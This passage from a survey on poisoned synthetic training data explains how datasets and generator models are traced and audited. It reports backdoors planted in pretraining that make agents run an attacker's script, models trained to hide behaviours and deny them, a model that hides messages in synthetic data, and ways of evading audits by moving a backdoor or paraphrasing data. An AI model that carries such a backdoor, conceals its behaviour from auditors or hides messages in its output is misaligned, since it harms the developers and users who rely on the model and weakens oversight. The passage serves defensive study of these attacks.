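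Real datasets often lack these fields for examples the team didn't generate itself. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes an attack detector trained on 464,092 examples. The team generated 5,300 of them with a language model. About 38,000 others came from existing datasets that labelled them as synthetic, but the paper doesn't identify their generators. There is no sign that any of these examples are poisoned. But if one poisoned generator had written 3% of the 38,000, it would have supplied more than 1,000 examples, about as many as Pallakonda and colleagues needed to teach a model to steal credentials. A generator would, however, have much less freedom with a detector's labels than with full replies.

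### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code. A *signed manifest* is a list of the hashes of all the examples in a dataset, signed with the publisher's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list and whether the examples have changed since. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing both model weights and training data, so that a platform can verify which checkpoint it runs.

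A record of where data came from helps only if someone checks the data against it. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents requested each plugin by the hash of a reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched that hash, as Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*.

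Records can also get separated from the data. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) notes that signed metadata can disappear or become invalid when people convert and repost images. Text datasets are probably no safer, since anyone can copy the replies into a new file and publish them without the manifest.

### Watermarks that reach the next model

A watermark avoids this problem by marking the text itself. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens count as "green" at each position, and the generator is slightly more likely to choose them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model trained on such text learns a weaker version of the same bias.

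*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a test for this. The investigator feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and notes which token the model considers most likely at each position. If S is the share of these predictions that are green, γ is the share expected by chance and N is the number of predictions, then the bias in standard deviations is

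z = (S − γ) / √(γ · (1 − γ) / N)

Suppose half of all tokens are green and the model predicts a green one 51% of the time. With 10,000 independent predictions, the z-score is 2, and a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text would score that high about 2% of the time. With 50,000, the z-score is about 4.5, and the chance is about four in a million. An investigator with plenty of text can therefore detect a very faint bias.

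In the 2024 experiments, the chance of a false match was below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, provided the investigator had the suspect model's weights. The 5% figure isn't a general threshold, because detection also depends on the watermark's strength, the model's size and the fine-tuning method, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains.

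The test can also produce false positives. The calculation assumes that the generator applied its bias token by token. If it didn't, a model that never saw the data may still predict too many green tokens because it writes like the generator. This is a problem here because a generator and target model with the same base are likely to write alike, and they are also the pair most likely to share a hidden trait.

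Adversarial training data is probably hard to trace with watermarks. A watermark in the attacks should leave little trace in a model that learns to reproduce only the replies. Many of the replies are short refusals with few possible wordings, which gives the generator little room to favour the watermark's green tokens. Only someone with the secret key can test for the watermark, so a developer who rents a generator depends on the company that owns it.

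### Secret markers in a dataset

A dataset's owner can add a marker without the generator's help. *Winter Soldier*, a 2026 ICLR paper by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, does this with a form of data poisoning. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, then uses an optimisation method to write texts that teach a model to connect the two. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the dataset. If a suspect model gives the secret response to the secret prompt, it was almost certainly trained on the marked data.

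Earlier ways of checking whether a model had trained on a particular text dataset needed the model's loss, which outsiders often can't get. *Winter Soldier* adapts a method from image datasets that needs only the model's top predictions. The researchers trained language models from scratch and needed to mark less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The probability of a false match was below 10⁻⁵⁵, and the models did no worse on standard tests.

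A simple calculation shows how the probability can become so small. Suppose the owner picks 15 secret tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and checks whether each one is among the model's ten most likely predictions. For a model that never saw the dataset, the chance of passing all 15 checks is

(10 / 50,000)¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶

The 0.005% figure applies to pretraining and may not carry over to a small fine-tuning set. In 5,000 replies of 400 tokens each, 0.005% would be 100 tokens, a quarter of one reply. If the number of marked examples matters more than their share, as it did for the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, a set that small would need a much larger share of marked text.

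An attacker could also use the method to plant a harmful response, and a filter that searched the dataset for that response would find nothing.

### What survives paraphrasing and mixing

The entries for paraphrasing in the next table are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | After paraphrasing | After mixing with other data |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each example | No longer matches | Still matches |
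| Provenance record | Survives if somebody updates it | Survives if each example keeps its own record |
| Watermark trace in the trained model | Weaker or gone | Detected with 5% watermarked text |
| *Winter Soldier* marker | Probably gone | Detected with under 0.005% marked tokens |

Paraphrasing a biased dataset could remove the watermark that identifies its source but keep much of the bias, since most of phantom transfer's effect survives paraphrasing. If the paraphrasing model adds its own watermark, that watermark will identify the paraphrasing model instead of the original generator.

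### Disclosure rules

Laws on training data require much less than a record of each example. Starting in January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. They must state whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining its purpose is optional. The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary from providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, includes a section for providers to state whether they generated training data with AI and which models they used.

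The European form could at least show that a generator and a target model come from the same family. Neither text requires companies to disclose the prompts, seeds or edits behind individual examples, so a company could comply fully without revealing anything about changes like those in Syros and colleagues' transcripts.

### Accurate records of bad sources

Even a complete and genuine record proves only where the data came from, not that the source was sound. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says that signatures, hashes and lineage records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

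Attackers have already exploited this gap in ordinary software. On 1 June 2026, the Miasma worm poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attackers had hijacked the publishing credentials, so the malicious packages carried valid supply-chain signatures. Checking those signatures would have correctly confirmed that the packages came through the official channel. A stolen key would likewise let an attacker put a valid signature on a poisoned dataset.

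A record of where data came from can miss a teacher model's traits even when nothing was stolen. A full record of the original owl experiment would name the teacher, list every filter, and include the system prompt, which would show the teacher's preference for owls. If the teacher had acquired that preference during its own training, the system prompt field would be empty and the other entries, though accurate, would not show the preference.

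## Auditing the generator and the model it trained

When records can't show what a generator has learned, a developer has to test for it. They can test the generator before it writes anything, the dataset it produces, or the model trained on that dataset. A fault may be visible in only one of these. For example, every training example can look normal while a hidden preference still shows up when someone questions the trained model.

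### Why clean fine-tuning doesn't clear a generator

A team may download a base model, fine-tune it on data it has checked line by line, and use the result as a generator. The team knows what it added, but not what the base model had already learned. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues mentioned earlier, a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining text survived three later stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made agents of three sizes download and run an attacker's script when a request mentioned a certain ordinary-looking kind of file path.

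After all three clean stages, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 samples for 92.7% of triggered prompts. It did so in 50.9% of individual samples, which is the rate an auditor who tries each prompt once should expect. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% of prompts and 1.8% of samples. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts, so this backdoor evidently works on some prompts and hardly ever on others. An auditor therefore learns more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few.

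Clean supervised fine-tuning, which taught the 4-billion-parameter model the chat format, strengthened the backdoor. Straight after pretraining, the model produced the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the file-path trigger, and on only 1.3% in the lowest of three runs, so a test of the base model could have missed the problem almost entirely. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0% and the lowest run was 83.8%.

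The poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the documents showed sample conversations instead, the success rate was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned belief, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the belief.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of a clean model's. A model with a clean fine-tuning history and good test results can therefore still have a serious backdoor. But the experiment covered only a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour, such as flaws tailored to each program, would also survive.

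A generator that only writes text can't run a command, but if its prompts happened to contain the trigger, it could write the command into example transcripts, and the target model could learn the command from them. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, and a developer could check the commands in generated transcripts the same way.

### Interviewing a generator before use

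In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated interviews uncover hidden behaviour. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit. In one behaviour that directly threatens generated data, the model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes it is writing synthetic data. An ordinary chat would be unlikely to reveal this, so an auditor would have to give the model the kind of prompts it will receive in the pipeline.

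The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. When a helper model wrote large batches of varied prompts for it, its success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt. The method used to train the behaviour mattered as much. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

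Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates such interviews. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Giving the *AuditBench* investigator summaries of Petri's interviews slightly lowered its success, to 30.9%. Many of Petri's standard scenarios concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involved. The investigator also relied on the summaries and questioned the model only about a third as often. The summaries did help with some behaviours: in 41 of 64 investigations with them, the investigator caught a model that wrongly deferred to users, compared with 17 without them.

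These success rates don't include a false alarm rate, because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior. An investigator that must make ten guesses will make ten even about a generator that has no hidden behavior.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this. An add-on to version 3 of Petri runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and its usual surrounding software. The equivalent for a generator would be to audit it inside the actual data pipeline.

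### Reading the dataset and questioning the model

An auditor who can read the training data has a better idea of what to ask the trained model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training, and had it score the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times.

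| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

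The adapted requests made the biggest difference. In one attack, the model answered harmful requests only if they were written in a cipher. The auditor would have had no reason to try a cipher without seeing the training data. It worked out the cipher from a few examples, asked a harmful question in it and decoded the answer.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing a single false alarm. It assumes a 1% false alarm rate, which is one audit because only 100 audits were of harmless jobs. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. Even if the 56.2% and 1% rates are accurate, many alarms would be false when poisoning is rare. If one dataset in 100 were poisoned, only about 36% of alarms would be real.

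Repeating the audit helped. When another auditor reviewed ten separate audits, each with access to the dataset and questions only, it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms. Each of the ten audits cost about $1, for a total of about $10, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. The dataset contained only number lists from a misaligned teacher model. When the auditor did become suspicious, it was often because it mistook the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

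Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before fine-tuning. If someone had poisoned the base model, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor could be present both before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the two versions would not reveal it.

### Questioning models after phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues audited models trained on the kind of data their filters had failed to clean. Some students had acquired a general preference for Ronald Reagan. Others had a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan.

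One audit consisted of four direct questions, including what the model's favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. In another, the auditor supplied the opening words of an answer, such as the start of a statement of loyalty, and let the model continue. This works only if the auditor controls the start of the model's output, which OpenAI's service didn't allow. The table shows how often GPT-5 then judged that something was wrong.

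| Model | Preference, direct questions | Preference, fixed openings | Backdoor, direct questions | Backdoor, fixed openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | not possible | 20% | not possible |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | not possible | 10% | not possible |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions exposed the general preference every time, but the judge also flagged the unpoisoned model 30% of the time. For the backdoored students, detection fell to an average of 27.5%. Most of those detections came from Gemma-3, and the judge flagged the other three students little or no more often than the unpoisoned model. The low rate is expected because none of the questions contained the trigger.

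Even when the judge was right to raise an alarm, it often failed to identify the cause. With direct questions, it recognised that someone had steered the students' opinions in 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the student, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. For the backdoored students, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

The 100% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because a question about favourites is well suited to detecting poison that changes the model's favourites. The only unpoisoned model was also a Gemma-3, so the false alarm rates for the other three models are unknown.

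Petri's scores barely separated the poisoned models from the clean one. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much attention a model needs, the students with the general preference scored 6.2 to 7.8 and the clean model 6.4. When the researchers told the auditor to look for favouritism, the students scored 4.0 to 6.4 and the clean model 4.5. The new instructions alone lowered the clean model's score by 1.9 points, as much as the largest gap between it and any of these students. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives, and notes that Petri began as a tool for exploration.

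Instructions to look for a backdoor didn't help either. The backdoored students scored 2.3 to 5.2 for backdoor behaviour, and the clean model scored 4.8.

### What a model's internals add

Inspecting a model's weights or internal activity can reveal traces of behaviour that never appears during an interview. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, works because models memorise some of their training data. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output probabilities. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The tests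 covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner depends on the poison turning up in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, where only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter. Comparing the internal activity of two models on the same texts made that one stand out, so this method can reveal poison that is too rare to notice by reading.

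Other methods examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic that can pick out a word or fragment of the trigger from the entire vocabulary. But an attacker who knows which weights the method examines can plant the backdoor in others. Doing so reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the attack.

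Many of these methods look for what fine-tuning changed. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) has a language model review a one-page summary of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. Any backdoor already in the base model would not appear in that difference. The paper also mentions an earlier check whose weight signal responds to any low-rank edit, so it would probably flag harmless LoRA training too.

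Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, five tools that use the internals raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on those with the strongest training against confession. One tool adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads, and overall success fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues did find cases where the internals helped. In one model that opposed AI regulation, features related to AI governance led the investigator to the answer in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 through chat alone. Batches of varied prompts did even better on that model.

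### When a trial run misleads

Before training the target model, a developer can train a smaller student model on the data and audit the student. This tests the data's effects directly, including those that no filter can detect. But the results may not carry over to the target model.

The data's effect depends heavily on the student, even when the data doesn't require a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues had Gemma-3 write 20,000 examples favouring Reagan and another 20,000 favouring Catholicism, then trained three further students on each set. The table shows how often each student named the favoured subject. After training on clean data, none of the students ever named it.

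| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

A developer who used Gemma 4 for the trial might have approved data that makes Qwen3 name Reagan almost every time. Qwen3 would have been the best choice for detecting the Reagan data and the worst for the Catholicism data. For subliminal learning through number lists, the trial student usually needs the same starting weights as the target model, and a smaller model from the same family generally has different ones.

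Small students can also be too weak to show a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, with 32 samples per prompt. The smallest model produced the command in 0.7% of single samples. An auditor who already knew the trigger and tried 100 different prompts once each would have about a 50% chance of never seeing the command. The poison was in the pretraining text, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effects of poisoned fine-tuning data.

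The smaller model didn't save much computing power in that case. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.0 hours for the smallest model and 7.7 hours for the largest on the same number of graphics processors. A developer whose target model is hundreds of times bigger than the trial student would save much more, but the difference in scale would also be much larger.

Running a trial on a smaller dataset can also hide a backdoor. If a backdoor needs about 250 poisoned examples and the full dataset has just that many, a random tenth of the data would contain about 25, and the trial would miss it. The trial would be much more likely to detect a preference that depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, since random sampling keeps that percentage roughly the same. The trial also has to use the real mix of data, because poisoned examples that do nothing alone can take effect when combined with clean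 ones.

Trials can also produce false alarms. A student trained with LoRA may pick up a hidden preference from 10,000 examples even if a fully fine-tuned target model would not. A student trained on very short answers may look odd only because its own answers are short. The developer therefore needs a comparison student, trained the same way on a trusted model's answers to the same prompts.

Several training runs on each dataset are necessary because chance has a large effect. The three smallest models in Hu and colleagues' experiment had identical training recipes, but their success rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. At the prices Egler and colleagues paid, training three students on the generated data and three on the trusted data would cost about $720, and auditing each once would cost about $6. The most informative trial student is a copy of the target model, if the developer can afford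 to train one.
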